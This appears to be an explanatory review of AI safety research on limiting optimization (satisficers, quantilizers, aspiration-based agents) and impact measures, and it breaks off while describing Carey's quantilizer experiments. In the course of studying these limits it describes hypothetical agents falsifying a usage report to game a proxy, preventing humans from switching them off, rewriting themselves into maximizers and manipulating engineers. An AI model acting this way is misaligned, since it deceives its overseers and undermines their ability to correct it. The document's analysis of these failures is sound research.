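# Limiting Optimization and Limiting Impact: Two Lines of AI Safety Research and What Descends from Them

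## Two kinds of limit on an AI system, and how descent between methods is judged

Some proposals for making AI systems safer limit how hard a system pursues its objective, and others limit how much it changes the world in the process. Researchers developed the early versions of both between roughly 2012 and 2016, mostly for hypothetical systems far more capable than any that existed then. Developers now routinely use similar methods. They keep a language model close to its starting point while they train it, and they forbid coding agents to delete things without permission. Whether these methods descend from the early proposals or only resemble them is a historical question, and deciding what would count as evidence takes some care.

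### Maximizers, proxies and two worries

Both kinds of proposal react to the same model of an agent, the expected-utility maximizer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, notes in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), its announcement of a paper by its researcher Jessica Taylor, that the field of AI commonly uses this model for idealized agents. Such an agent has a utility function U, which gives a number to every outcome o. For each action a, it weighs the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads there, and adds up the results:

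EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

The agent then takes the action with the highest total. The rule sets no threshold at which a plan is good enough. If one plan's total is higher than another's by a millionth, the agent takes the higher-scoring plan, whatever else that plan involves.

That can cause harm because designers cannot write down everything they care about. Instead, they give the system a proxy objective, a score that may differ from the true objective, which is what they actually want. MIRI's example is a maximizer that is given the task of making money on the stock market and does not consider whether it causes a crash. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a later agenda by Taylor and three MIRI colleagues, including Yudkowsky (2016), adds that greater capability can make the problem worse. A system that learns to play a video game for points will switch to exploiting glitches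 once it can find them, and a smarter system finds more of them.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when somebody optimizes for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, distinguishes four forms, which tend to appear in turn as optimization gets stronger. In the regressional form, the highest scores are partly luck. In the causal form, the agent raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In the extremal form, the search reaches conditions so unusual that the old correlation between proxy and goal fails. In the adversarial form, another optimizer, possibly one inside the system itself, games the proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues from the law that misspecification is inevitable, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore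 needs a principled limit on optimization. This argument supports having a limit but gives much less help with where to put it, since someone who cannot locate the breaking point cannot be sure that a given limit lies below it.

The other worry is about the size of the agent's effects. Taylor and colleagues imagine a team that asks an AI system to plan the search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve of a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies. It might well object to a plan to spread robotic laboratories across the planet, which would run experiments quickly but badly damage the biosphere. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) gives the example of an AI that values paperclips. Whatever led it to make the first few can lead it to make more, so even a simple objective may lead to an impact with no upper bound. Stuart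 Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) argues that if designers could ensure that an AI has little impact, many goals that would otherwise be unsafe would become safe, even for a very powerful system.

An optimization limit addresses the worry about a wrong objective by restricting how hard the system pushes its score. An impact limit restricts how much the system changes the world. The two kinds of rule differ in what they measure, but the worries behind them overlap a good deal, because large effects do harm mainly when the objective has left something out.

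### The pink car and the 2016 agenda

The clearest early statement of the difference is *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, posted in March 2016 on Arbital, a wiki that carried much of his writing on AI alignment. It concerns an artificial general intelligence that carries out limited tasks for its users. In its example, the task is to paint all the cars on Earth pink, and the difficulty is getting the system to do only that. The system should not fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, paint the cars white and light them with pink lamps because white paint is cheaper, or use nanotechnology that keeps replicating after the last car is painted.

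Yudkowsky's list has separate entries for "safe impact measure" and "mild optimization". An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an agent's action changes the world. The hope is that "big impact" is a simpler idea than "bad impact", which depends on the whole of human values, and that an agent that avoids all big impacts will therefore avoid the bad ones. Mild optimization aims to have an agent do a task well enough and stop. Yudkowsky calls it related to low impact but distinct, because a low-impact agent may still be a maximizer. If its task were to paint one car pink, such an agent would do so and then try as hard as possible to reduce its other effects towards zero, perhaps by freezing everything within reach or by altering people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour.

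The wiki entry *Mild optimization* also describes the converse failure, in which an agent that only optimizes mildly might find a plan that takes little effort but still fills galaxies with pink cars. The entry therefore treats mild optimization and low impact as complementary. Mildness reduces the optimization pressure on an impact measure that may contain a subtle flaw, and the impact measure rules out easy plans with enormous consequences. This follows the security engineer's practice of making each part safe on its own while still assuming that it has a fault.

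The MIRI agenda of 2016 keeps the same division. Of the eight research topics that Taylor and colleagues list, impact measures are the sixth and mild optimization the seventh. Under impact measures, they ask what kind of penalty would lead a system to pursue its goals with minimal side effects, meaning changes that the task did not call for. An AI that builds a house for a homeless family should not strip the neighbours' houses for materials. But it should let the family move in, and a crude penalty on change might reward it for keeping them out. The earlier work they discuss here is by Armstrong and Levinstein, and by Dario Amodei and colleagues in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Under mild optimization, they ask how a system could pursue its goals "without trying too hard". They discuss Nick Bostrom's suggestion that an agent accept any option above a threshold, and Taylor's own quantilizer,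 which samples at random from the higher-scoring part of ordinary behaviour.

One of Taylor and colleagues' examples of excessive optimization is a system that is penalized for side effects and uses every resource it has to keep bystanders from noticing it. An impact measure is a proxy for the harm its designers want to avoid, so a maximizer will exploit its flaws as it would those of any other score. Taylor and colleagues ultimately want both limited optimization and limited impact in the same system.

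Other texts separate the two kinds of limit less sharply. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk MIRI published in 2017, presents impact penalties and mild optimization as two responses to a single problem, negative side effects. In its example, a robot could make a sandwich with a 99.9% chance of success, but could raise that to 99.9999% by making sure that no human can switch it off. An impact penalty would discourage this interference, and so would letting the robot settle for 99.9%. *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* lists guarding against mistakes in the utility function as one use of an impact measure, though that is usually the purpose of an optimization limit. In *Limited AGI* (February 2017), Yudkowsky classed mild optimization among very general limitations on a system and described low impact as a hybrid, since a successful penalty also changes what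 the AI wants to do.

The distinction still holds, but the hazard a method addresses is a poor basis for sorting it. In the sandwich case, two remedies for the same hazard differ in what they limit. One limits how hard the system optimizes its score, and the other limits how much it changes the world.

### Four ways to free a disk

An invented example shows the difference. An agent has to free space on a company's disk, and its proxy objective is the free space shown in the usage report. For each of the agent's four plans, the table gives the probability that a human administrator would choose it, its proxy score, and the irreversible change it causes, in the same units as the score.

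| Plan | Ordinary probability | Proxy score | Irreversible change | Score minus change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Compress logs | 0.50 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B. Delete temporary files | 0.30 | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| C. Delete old backups | 0.19 | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| D. Falsify the usage report | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 99 |

A maximizer picks D. A false report can show any amount of free space, and the disk stays as full as it was.

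Suppose instead that the agent samples from the top fifth of ordinary behaviour, ranked by proxy score. It takes plans from the top of the ranking until their combined probability reaches 0.20. D supplies 0.01 of that and C the other 0.19, so the agent falsifies the report 5% of the time and deletes the backups 95% of the time. No plan can become more than five times as likely as it was among administrators, which is the idea behind the quantilizer's guarantee. Falsification stays uncommon because administrators rarely do it, but they delete backups in nearly one case out of five, so a fivefold increase makes deletion the usual outcome. The average irreversible change rises from 16.7 under ordinary behaviour to about 76, which is within the factor of five but still bad for the company.

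*Low impact agency* (2023) gives the usual form of an impact limit as V − μP, where V is the value of a plan, P its impact and μ the weight on the penalty. The last column of the table applies this limit alone, with μ = 1. The backups are safe because C now scores lowest, but D wins with 99 because altering one report changes very little. A heavier penalty doesn't make the agent choose B, the sensible middle option, because B has a lower V than D and causes more change, so it loses to D at every weight. The agent gives up the falsification only when μ exceeds 80, and then it chooses A, the plan that frees the least space on paper. This is a small version of a problem that *Low impact agency* treats as unsolved. If the weight is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty permits the impact it was meant to prevent.

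When the agent applies both limits, it ranks the plans by score minus change and samples from the top fifth of that ranking. Of that 0.2, D again makes up 0.01, and B now makes up the remaining 0.19. The agent therefore deletes temporary files 95% of the time and falsifies the report 5% of the time. The penalty prevents the loss of the backups that sampling alone allowed, and sampling limits how often the agent files the false report that the penalty alone allowed.

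The result depends on the numbers. It requires an exploit that has little impact on the world and a destructive act that people commonly commit. If every way of cheating had a large impact, an impact limit might be enough. Neither rule removes the last 5%. To do that, the designers would have to repair the objective or remove falsification from the behaviour they sample from.

### Four grades of relation between methods

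A current method may have the same form as an early proposal without having been influenced by it. Four grades of relation are enough to distinguish these cases.

The strongest is stated descent, in which a later work names an earlier proposal as the source of its method, directly or through a chain of citations. The place to look is the method section, next to the equations or the algorithm. For example, Taylor and colleagues invite researchers to extend the quantilizer to settings where ordinary behaviour is hard to specify. A paper that did this and identified its method as a modification of Taylor's sampling rule would qualify.

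The relation is an inherited problem when a later work takes its problem from an earlier proposal and its method from somewhere else. The MIRI agenda contains an example on another subject, detecting cases that a system's training data leave undecided. Taylor and colleagues credit the problem's name to a 2014 agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, but the techniques they survey for it (Bayesian classifiers, active learning, conformal prediction) come from statistics and machine learning. The evidence for this grade is usually in introductions and problem statements.

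A link drawn afterwards is a connection that someone points out between methods that already exist. Engineers have long stopped training a model before it fits its training data too closely, a practice called early stopping. Taylor and colleagues describe it as an ad hoc form of mild optimization, and they see a similar restraint in chess programs that search fewer moves ahead so that people can enjoy playing against them. Both comparisons are fair, but they do not show that early stopping came from AI safety research. Such links often appear in related-work sections, where the wording and dates need checking.

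The remaining category is resemblance, a similarity of form or purpose with no documented influence. For example, a company that requires two signatures before anyone deletes a backup has an impact limit of sorts, but people can think of that rule without having read about impact measures.

These grades describe a method's history and don't measure whether it works. If two methods share the same mathematics, a theorem about one holds for the other, even if their inventors knew nothing of each other's work. Descent matters for judging how much the theoretical work of the 2010s contributed to the safeguards that developers now use.

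Reference lists are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest to misread. An entry shows only that the authors knew of a work, or at least wanted to mention it. Taylor and colleagues cite the impact penalties in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* partly to report that each has significant drawbacks, yet someone counting citations would treat this as influence on method.

The absence of a citation proves even less, because ideas also travel through conversations, talks and drafts. The acknowledgements of the MIRI agenda thank Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, for "seeding many of the initial ideas". The agenda's reference list includes that paper and several of his blog posts, but a reader could not tell from the list that he had helped to start the agenda. The list also cites Armstrong and Levinstein's work as an unpublished 2015 draft, with a link to a file-sharing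 service, two years before *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* appeared. Anyone who picked up the idea in between had no published version of that paper to cite. A verdict of resemblance therefore means that nobody has documented an influence, and an interview or an old draft could overturn it.

Shared authors are weak evidence too, though they make influence more plausible. Taylor and colleagues say Christiano strongly shaped two topics, informed oversight and the imitation of humans, but neither is a limit on optimization or impact. They cite Armstrong on impact measures, but thank him especially for discussions of a different topic, how to remove a system's incentives to gather resources or resist its operators. Similarly, plex and TurnTrout (2020) wrote a wiki definition that presents mild optimization as a way to mitigate Goodhart's law. TurnTrout is Alexander Turner, who researched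 impact measures. His part in the definition shows that he knew both lines of work, but we would need a statement in a paper, a draft or a letter to show that he built one method from the other.

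## Satisficers: agents that aim for enough

The simplest way to limit optimization is to let an agent stop once a result is good enough. Economists had a theory of such agents long before AI researchers took an interest in them. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options well, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. Simon doubted that people and firms have the information or the computing power for this. In his alternative, which he called satisficing, they set an aspiration level, the least they will accept, and search until they find an option that reaches it.

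In *Satisficing*, a survey of the research that followed, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) point out that Simon's agents may have several aspiration levels at once. A house buyer can have one for price and another for floor size, and can lower either if the search keeps failing. According to the survey, satisficing usually does worse than optimizing if an agent knows every possible outcome and its probability. It can do better if nobody can list the outcomes, or if no computer can find the best option, as in chess with its roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games.

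AI safety researchers wanted satisficing for a different reason. Simon's agents stop searching early because of their own limitations. A very capable AI system could easily search much further, but its designers want it to stop anyway because its proxy objective may be wrong. Its restraint therefore has to come entirely from its decision rule.

### Three rules that share a name

Writers on AI safety have used "satisficer" for at least three different rules. The first caps the utility function at c, so the agent maximizes the expected value of min(U, c) and gains nothing from utility above the cap. The second lets the agent take any action a whose expected utility EU(a) is at least some threshold t. The third, which is the closest to Simon's, is a stopping rule under which the agent looks at options one at a time and takes the first adequate one.

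Capping utility doesn't make an agent mild. In the example from Arbital's entry on mild optimization, utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But the agent still prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. Suppose the agent has painted its car, and each further inspection removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance of failure. The probability of success rises from 0.9 to 0.99, then 0.999, and so on, but it never reaches 1, so the agent always has a reason to inspect again. If it can always gain a little certainty by using a little more energy, it will use all the energy it can get.

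Penalizing the agent for using resources would stop this. With a penalty of 0.0001 per inspection, the agent makes the inspection that raises its chances from 0.999 to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009, and skips the next, which would gain only 0.00009. But then the penalty is what restrains the agent, and the cap contributes very little. The designers also have to set penalties for everything else the agent might use up or damage, and if they could do that reliably, they would have less need of a cap.

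A threshold removes the pressure towards certainty. With t = 0.95, plans with a 0.96 and a 0.9999 chance of success both pass, and the rule doesn't rank them. Thresholds can also allow strange gambles. A comment under Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the post that set off most of this debate, describes a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is ten, so a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips could accept the gamble. An agent whose utility is capped at nine paperclips values the same gamble at almost nothing and makes nine paperclips. Designers could combine the two rules by putting the threshold on the capped utility. This would exclude the long shot but still allow even drastic plans if they were likely enough to succeed.

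An agent with a stopping rule takes the first adequate plan it finds, so its choice depends on the order in which it searches. If the first adequate plan it considers is hiring a painter, it hires a painter. If a powerful planning program lists the most effective plans first, the first adequate plan will also be the most extreme. Simon could leave the order to circumstances, since people look at houses as they come on the market, but the designers of an AI system have to choose an order or find out which one its training has produced.

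### The argument that satisficers become maximizers

Armstrong's post is about the threshold rule. It compares the utility to be expected if a maximizer of U exists with the utility to be expected if a satisficer of U exists:

E[U | a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists]

A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. So a satisficer with a strategy that reaches its target can also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer choose the strategy. Armstrong argues that this is the easier route when the strategy is complicated and the self-modification is simple. He concludes that, without very well-designed rules against such self-modification, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

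The inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer passes the threshold whenever remaining a satisficer would. Many other plans pass too, so to conclude that the agent will become a maximizer, Armstrong must also assume that its search favours easy plans and that a maximizer is easy to build. The second assumption is plausible for an agent that already scores its options, since taking the top-scoring option is about as simple as taking any high-scoring one. It is less obvious for a system that has no explicit scoring step to change.

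Several commenters asked why an agent that has already reached its target would change anything. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would in itself meet the target, while remaining a satisficer might not. A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so her expectation before the toss is ½ · 8 + ½ · 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. She can reach the target only by rewriting herself as a maximizer, who would hold out for the 10 and so have an expectation of ½ · 8 + ½ · 10 = 9.

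Armstrong added the example to his post, but it proves less than it seems to, because Sally's target of nine is the highest expectation possible in this game and so already requires her to maximize. With a target of 8.5 she could stay as she is, and with 8.7 she would only need to commit to refusing the first offer 40% of the time. The example does show that a satisficer which judges each move separately can miss a target it could have reached by planning ahead. Another commenter noted that a satisficer which chooses whole strategies in advance doesn't need to rewrite itself. It behaves like a maximizer when only the best strategy reaches the target, and otherwise it still has a choice of strategies.

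Armstrong makes an exception for situations in which others punish an agent for being a maximizer. One commenter built on this, arguing that small demands could be a safer way to reach a small target, because an attempt to take over the world would provoke opposition and might fail. But a maximizer would also make small demands if they worked better, so the exception matters only if others can tell satisficers from maximizers.

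Forbidding self-modification would not block the argument, since a satisficer could also build a separate maximizer to gather resources for it. The maximizer might keep working after the satisficer had reached its target. The Arbital entry explains the underlying weakness using two properties of decision rules. A rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it would approve of continuing to follow it. It is reflectively stable if the agent would also reject replacing it with a different kind of rule. Satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 would accept building another satisficer, but it would also accept building a maximizer with a 0.99999999 chance of success. Maximizing is more stable, because a maximizer normally expects to lose utility by becoming anything that decides differently.

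The entry allows an exception if the agent reasons only with fixed, known algorithms that do not maximize and builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. Few useful agents would meet both conditions.

All of this depends on how the agent chooses among adequate plans, which the threshold rule leaves open. Armstrong seems to have moved towards this problem, judging by the titles of his March 2015 posts listed under the *Satisficer* tag on the forum LessWrong, "Satisficers' undefined behaviour" and "Defining a limited satisficer". If the agent picks the easiest adequate plan, a maximizer that is easy to build is a serious danger. If it picks at random, the danger depends on what share of the adequate plans are harmful, which may not be small. Quantilizers make random choice more precise by sampling from ordinary behaviour. The argument therefore supports the claim that a threshold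 guarantees nothing, but it gives little reason to predict that any particular satisficer will turn into a maximizer.

### Aiming at a target instead of above it

A maximizer can satisfy a threshold because a threshold sets no upper limit. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader suggested a utility function that rewards only an expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11, so that a paperclip maximizer would overshoot. Armstrong replied that this was just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. A later group of researchers kept the upper limit but did not have the agent maximize.

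*Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023) reports on an internship supervised by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. It quotes Armstrong's warning as the reason for a new design. The new agent tries to harvest exactly a certain number of apples in expectation, whereas a satisficer tries to harvest at least that number. The work continued in a project called SatisfIA, whose summary, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, explains the procedure with a shopping trip. An agent can stay at home, walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there two times in three and otherwise brings it home with nothing. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

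The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals that each action allows. Walking gives between 3 and 6 apples, and public transport gives between 2 and 4. Suppose the aspiration is 3 and the agent takes public transport. Three is halfway between 2 and 4, so if the agent reaches the market, its new aspiration is 4.5, halfway between the 3 and 6 apples it can get there. It then buys one pack or two with equal probability. If it doesn't reach the market, it gets nothing. The average is ⅔ · 4.5 = 3. This rescaling keeps each new aspiration within reach and the overall expectation equal to the original aspiration, if the agent's model of the world is correct.

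An agent that only has to hit an exact target in expectation can still produce extreme results. The SatisfIA summary gives the example of an agent that has to restore the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could toss a weighted coin to choose between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. An agent that wants four apples could accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of building a machine that makes 4,000. Changing "at least" to "exactly" rules out plans that are certain to build a maximizer, but still allows plans that might build one, so the agent needs some further reason to prefer moderate plans.

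In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Dima, Fischer and colleagues, including Heitzig, replace the single target for such reasons with a set of acceptable values for several quantities at once. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. At every step, the agent may choose one candidate action freely. The algorithm then finds other actions to offset it, and gives the free choice as much probability as possible while keeping the expected totals within the acceptable set. The totals are guaranteed to stay within the set in finite environments where no state recurs, if the agent knows the probabilities of what its actions will lead to.

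The free choice is where the safety criteria enter. One criterion is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it malfunctioned or tried to. Another is the distance between the agent's behaviour and a default policy, for example one learned by watching people do similar tasks. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any such criterion outright, since that would bring back the problem with maximizers. Their agent makes an action less likely as its combined risk score rises:

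π(a) ∝ exp(−β Σ αⱼ gⱼ(a))

Here each gⱼ is a criterion, αⱼ is its weight, and β sets how strongly the scores count. Disordering potential concerns what the agent could do to the world, so this design combines an optimization limit with something close to an impact limit.

The experimental support is thin. The 2023 internship report describes attempts to learn such behaviour by trial and error. They had some success with repeated choices among slot-machine-like options, and less in more complex settings. An ordinary maximizer only has to learn which action is best, even if it badly misjudges how good that action is, but an agent that aims at an exact total needs accurate values. In the experiments, early underestimates led the agents to take the highest-scoring actions at the start of each episode and overshoot the total. The experiments of Dima and colleagues test how much computation one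 part of the method takes, not whether the safety criteria prevent harm.

The SatisfIA summary assumes that designers must write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from whatever the system learns. This partly meets Arbital's condition that algorithms be fixed and known, but it excludes systems that consist of a single large neural network.

The reference list of Dima and colleagues includes Simon's 1956 paper on rational choice, Taylor's quantilizer paper and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but nothing by Armstrong. The 2023 report shows that his argument nevertheless motivated the exact target. The aspiration-based line is therefore a case of stated descent from satisficing, which the report names as the inspiration for its method, and it inherits a problem from Armstrong.

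### Satisficing in language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models, in a method called SITAlign. The method works while a model is writing and leaves its trained weights alone. The user picks one quality to maximize, such as helpfulness, and sets minimum levels for others, such as harmlessness. Separate reward models score each quality. For every next token (a word or part of a word), the program takes ten candidates, estimates the scores that the finished answer would get after each, and adjusts their probabilities:

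π(z) ∝ π₀(z) · exp((1/β₁) Σ λᵢ Qᵢ(z))

π₀(z) is the probability that the baseline model gives to token z, and Qᵢ(z) is the estimated final score for quality i. The constant β₁ controls how closely the result follows the baseline. The weight λᵢ on a secondary quality is zero if its minimum is already met with room to spare, and it rises when the minimum would otherwise be missed. In practice the program only approximates these weights, because calculating them exactly at every token would take too long.

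The case for using a minimum comes from a small test. Among answers from a 7-billion-parameter model that scored at least −12 on a harmlessness scale from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged over 90% to be harmless. In the main comparison, SITAlign beat a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the qualities by 22.3% on GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness, while meeting its minimum for harmlessness. The other method did better on harmlessness, so SITAlign's trade of some harmlessness for more helpfulness is sensible only if the minimum is set at the right level. The minimum applies to an expected score, so individual answers can fall below it.

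SITAlign maximizes its main objective and satisfices on the rest. As a safeguard against a wrong objective, this is nearly the reverse of what Armstrong and Yudkowsky were discussing, since they wanted the agent to stop pushing its main objective at some point. In SITAlign, the pull towards the baseline model limits the maximizing. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimization, the point at which a higher proxy score stops meaning a better result.

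The SITAlign paper credits the idea of minimum levels to Simon's 1956 paper, and Simon also thought it more realistic to set a separate aspiration level for each quality. Its mathematics comes from constrained optimization and earlier work on steering language models as they write. It cites neither Armstrong's posts nor Taylor's quantilizers, so on this evidence SITAlign descends from Simon and only resembles the satisficers of AI safety.

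## Quantilizers: sampling from the better part of ordinary behaviour

A satisficer's threshold does not determine which adequate plan the agent will take. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer chooses at random from the better part of ordinary behaviour. MIRI announced her paper in 2015, ahead of a workshop at a 2016 AI conference, and described quantilization as a formalization of satisficing. The quantilizer's cut-off, however, is a share of behaviour rather than a level of utility.

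To build one, designers choose a base distribution D, a proxy objective U and a fraction q between 0 and 1. D(a) might be the probability that a human in the agent's position would take action a. The agent ranks the actions by expected U, goes down the ranking until their combined probability under D reaches q, and samples from that part in proportion to D:

Q(a) = D(a)/q, if a lies wholly within the top fraction

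Q(a) = 0, if a lies wholly outside it

An action that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability. With q = 1 the agent imitates ordinary behaviour, and as q shrinks towards 0 it approaches a maximizer that can only choose actions with nonzero probability under D. MIRI calls the result a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Its example is a system meant to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. A maximizer would do this if it scored best, but a quantilizer is less likely to because people hardly ever do it.

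### The cap on each action

The safety argument rests on one inequality, which holds for every action:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Actions wholly inside the top fraction reach this limit exactly. The one on the boundary stays at or below it, since only part of its ordinary probability fits inside, and everything else has probability zero. Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a) ≥ 0 that the proxy objective leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

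Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

So the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from ordinary behaviour, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The designers don't need to know what the harm is, or even to have thought of it, as long as they believe ordinary behaviour causes little of it.

The cap also partly answers the argument that a satisficer might build a maximizer. MIRI points out that maximizing can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If people hand a decision to a maximizer once in a million cases, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand.

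Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher expected proxy score while giving the same guarantee. If a rule P keeps the expected value of every non-negative cost within 1/q times its ordinary level, it must do so for a cost that equals 1/D(a*) on a single action a* and zero on all others. This cost has expected value 1 under ordinary behaviour and P(a*)/D(a*) under P, so P(a*) cannot exceed D(a*)/q. The same argument applies to every action, so P must obey the same cap as the quantilizer. The best P can then do is what a quantilizer does, which is to give the top-ranked action all the probability the cap allows, then the next, and so on until no probability is left.

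According to a comment under *Explained simply: quantilizers*, the theorem assumes that the designers know nothing about the true cost except that the base policy's expected cost is bounded. Designers who know more can do better, for example by forbidding the deletion of backups if they know it is harmful.

The guarantee can be weak. In the disk-space example, with q = 0.2, the bound on expected irreversible change is five times the administrators' average of 16.71, or 83.55. The quantilizer's expected irreversible change is 76.05, close to the bound, because administrators so often delete backups. If they deleted backups in only 1% of cases and temporary files in 48%, the same quantilizer's expected irreversible change would be 8.55.

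With the original figures, the designers would do better to imitate the administrators. The quantilizer's expected proxy score is 62, so subtracting the bound leaves a guarantee of only 62 − 83.55 = −21.55. Imitation guarantees 34.4 − 16.71 = 17.69, which is more than any q below 1 guarantees.

### Low impact inside an optimization limit

The cost in Taylor's bound can be any non-negative quantity, including an impact measure. If ordinary behaviour changes the world by an average of m on some chosen scale, a quantilizer changes it by at most m/q on average. A quantilizer therefore has a kind of impact limit even without an explicit penalty for impact. The limit also applies to welcome changes, which is a problem if the designers want a large effect.

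Taylor's paper proposes a variant for this case, called targeted-impact quantilization. As MIRI explains, designers could ask for low impact only in chosen respects and leave the quantilizer free to have large effects elsewhere. They would hope to get much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm. Suppose an AI system designs water pumps. Its designers would be glad if a good pump changed millions of lives, but they would not want the system to tamper with its own computers or manipulate the engineers who read its designs. They would therefore ask for low impact in those two respects only. The main difficulty is separating the domains, since a design file can also contain a message to the engineers.

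One of the founding proposals for limiting optimization uses the language of low impact, and Taylor went on to lead the agenda that listed both topics. The two lines therefore overlap in their aims and researchers, but they differ in mechanism. A quantilizer's rule compares the probabilities of the agent's actions with those of ordinary behaviour and does not measure how much the world has changed.

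### Where the base distribution comes from

A quantilizer's behaviour depends heavily on the base distribution D, and nobody can write down the probability of each thing a sensible person might do. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn says designers should be able to sample from D many times without ever getting a bad output. He suggests that the natural substitute for writing D by hand is to train a generative model on human actions. Another comment under *Explained simply: quantilizers* proposes training a language model or another imitator that seems safe, drawing samples to estimate what score marks the top X percent, then drawing until a sample exceeds that score. With q = 0.01, this takes about a hundred draws for each accepted action, so very small values of q require a lot of computation.

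A learned model also makes errors that people don't. Suppose it produces some bizarre output once in 10,000 draws, and that output scores very well on the proxy. A 0.001-quantilizer could then choose it up to 10% of the time. The bound still holds relative to the model, but the designers wanted it to hold relative to human beings.

A very accurate model raises the opposite difficulty. If it can predict almost exactly what a person will do, its distribution leaves the quantilizer little to choose from. When one action has an ordinary probability of 0.99, a 0.1-quantilizer must still take it at least 90% of the time. People could add variety by randomizing their choices, but they are not very good at that. Another suggestion from forum discussions is to drop human behaviour and base each action's probability on its score on an impact measure. This would combine the two kinds of limit in a single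 rule, with the impact measure defining what counts as ordinary, but the quantilizer would inherit any mistake in that measure.

### Hidden benefits and Carey's experiments

The bound limits expected cost, but a quantilizer can still lose the benefits of ordinary behaviour. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have an unforeseen effect worth +1,000 and the other half one worth −1,000, so that ordinary behaviour breaks even. If the harmful half ranks higher on the proxy, a 0.5-quantilizer takes only harmful actions and loses 1,000 every time. The bound allows this because the expected cost has only doubled from 500, but the benefits that used to offset it are gone. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

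Ryan Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when this matters. He writes true performance as U + I, where I is the part that the designer left out of the proxy, and assumes that the demonstrations lose no more than k through I on average. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but must then show it by example. Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on what values I can take:

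| Values the hidden part can take | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilizer, with a suitable q | Its expected U, minus k/q |
| Never below −c | Maximizer or imitator, whichever guarantees more | Highest U minus c, or the demonstrations' average U minus k |
| No limit either way | Imitator | The demonstrations' average U minus k |

Quantilizing is the right compromise if the proxy can overestimate an action's true value but never underestimate it. That assumption is plausible for a self-contained task with a well-understood benefit, but much less plausible for an agent with wide and lasting effects on the world. For such an agent, only imitation still provides a guarantee.

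Carey's analysis also distinguishes quantilizers from a simpler agent that adds a bonus for human-like behaviour to the proxy and takes the action with the highest total. Such an agent settles on one action, which may do enormous hidden harm. In the disk-space example, an agent that maximizes U(a) + 10 · ln D(a) scores falsifying the report at about 54 and deleting the backups at about 43. It therefore falsifies the report every time, a hundred times as often as the administrators do.

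Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that differed from the true one:

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | Position to the right | −1 for each time step |
| Hopper: make a simulated robot move | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time before the episode ends, plus distance |
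| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, less a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

Carey played all the Mountain Car games, split the playing of the Hopper games with a student volunteer, and took the pinball games from a public dataset. To approximate a quantilizer, he ranked these demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate those in the top fraction. He compared the result with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy.

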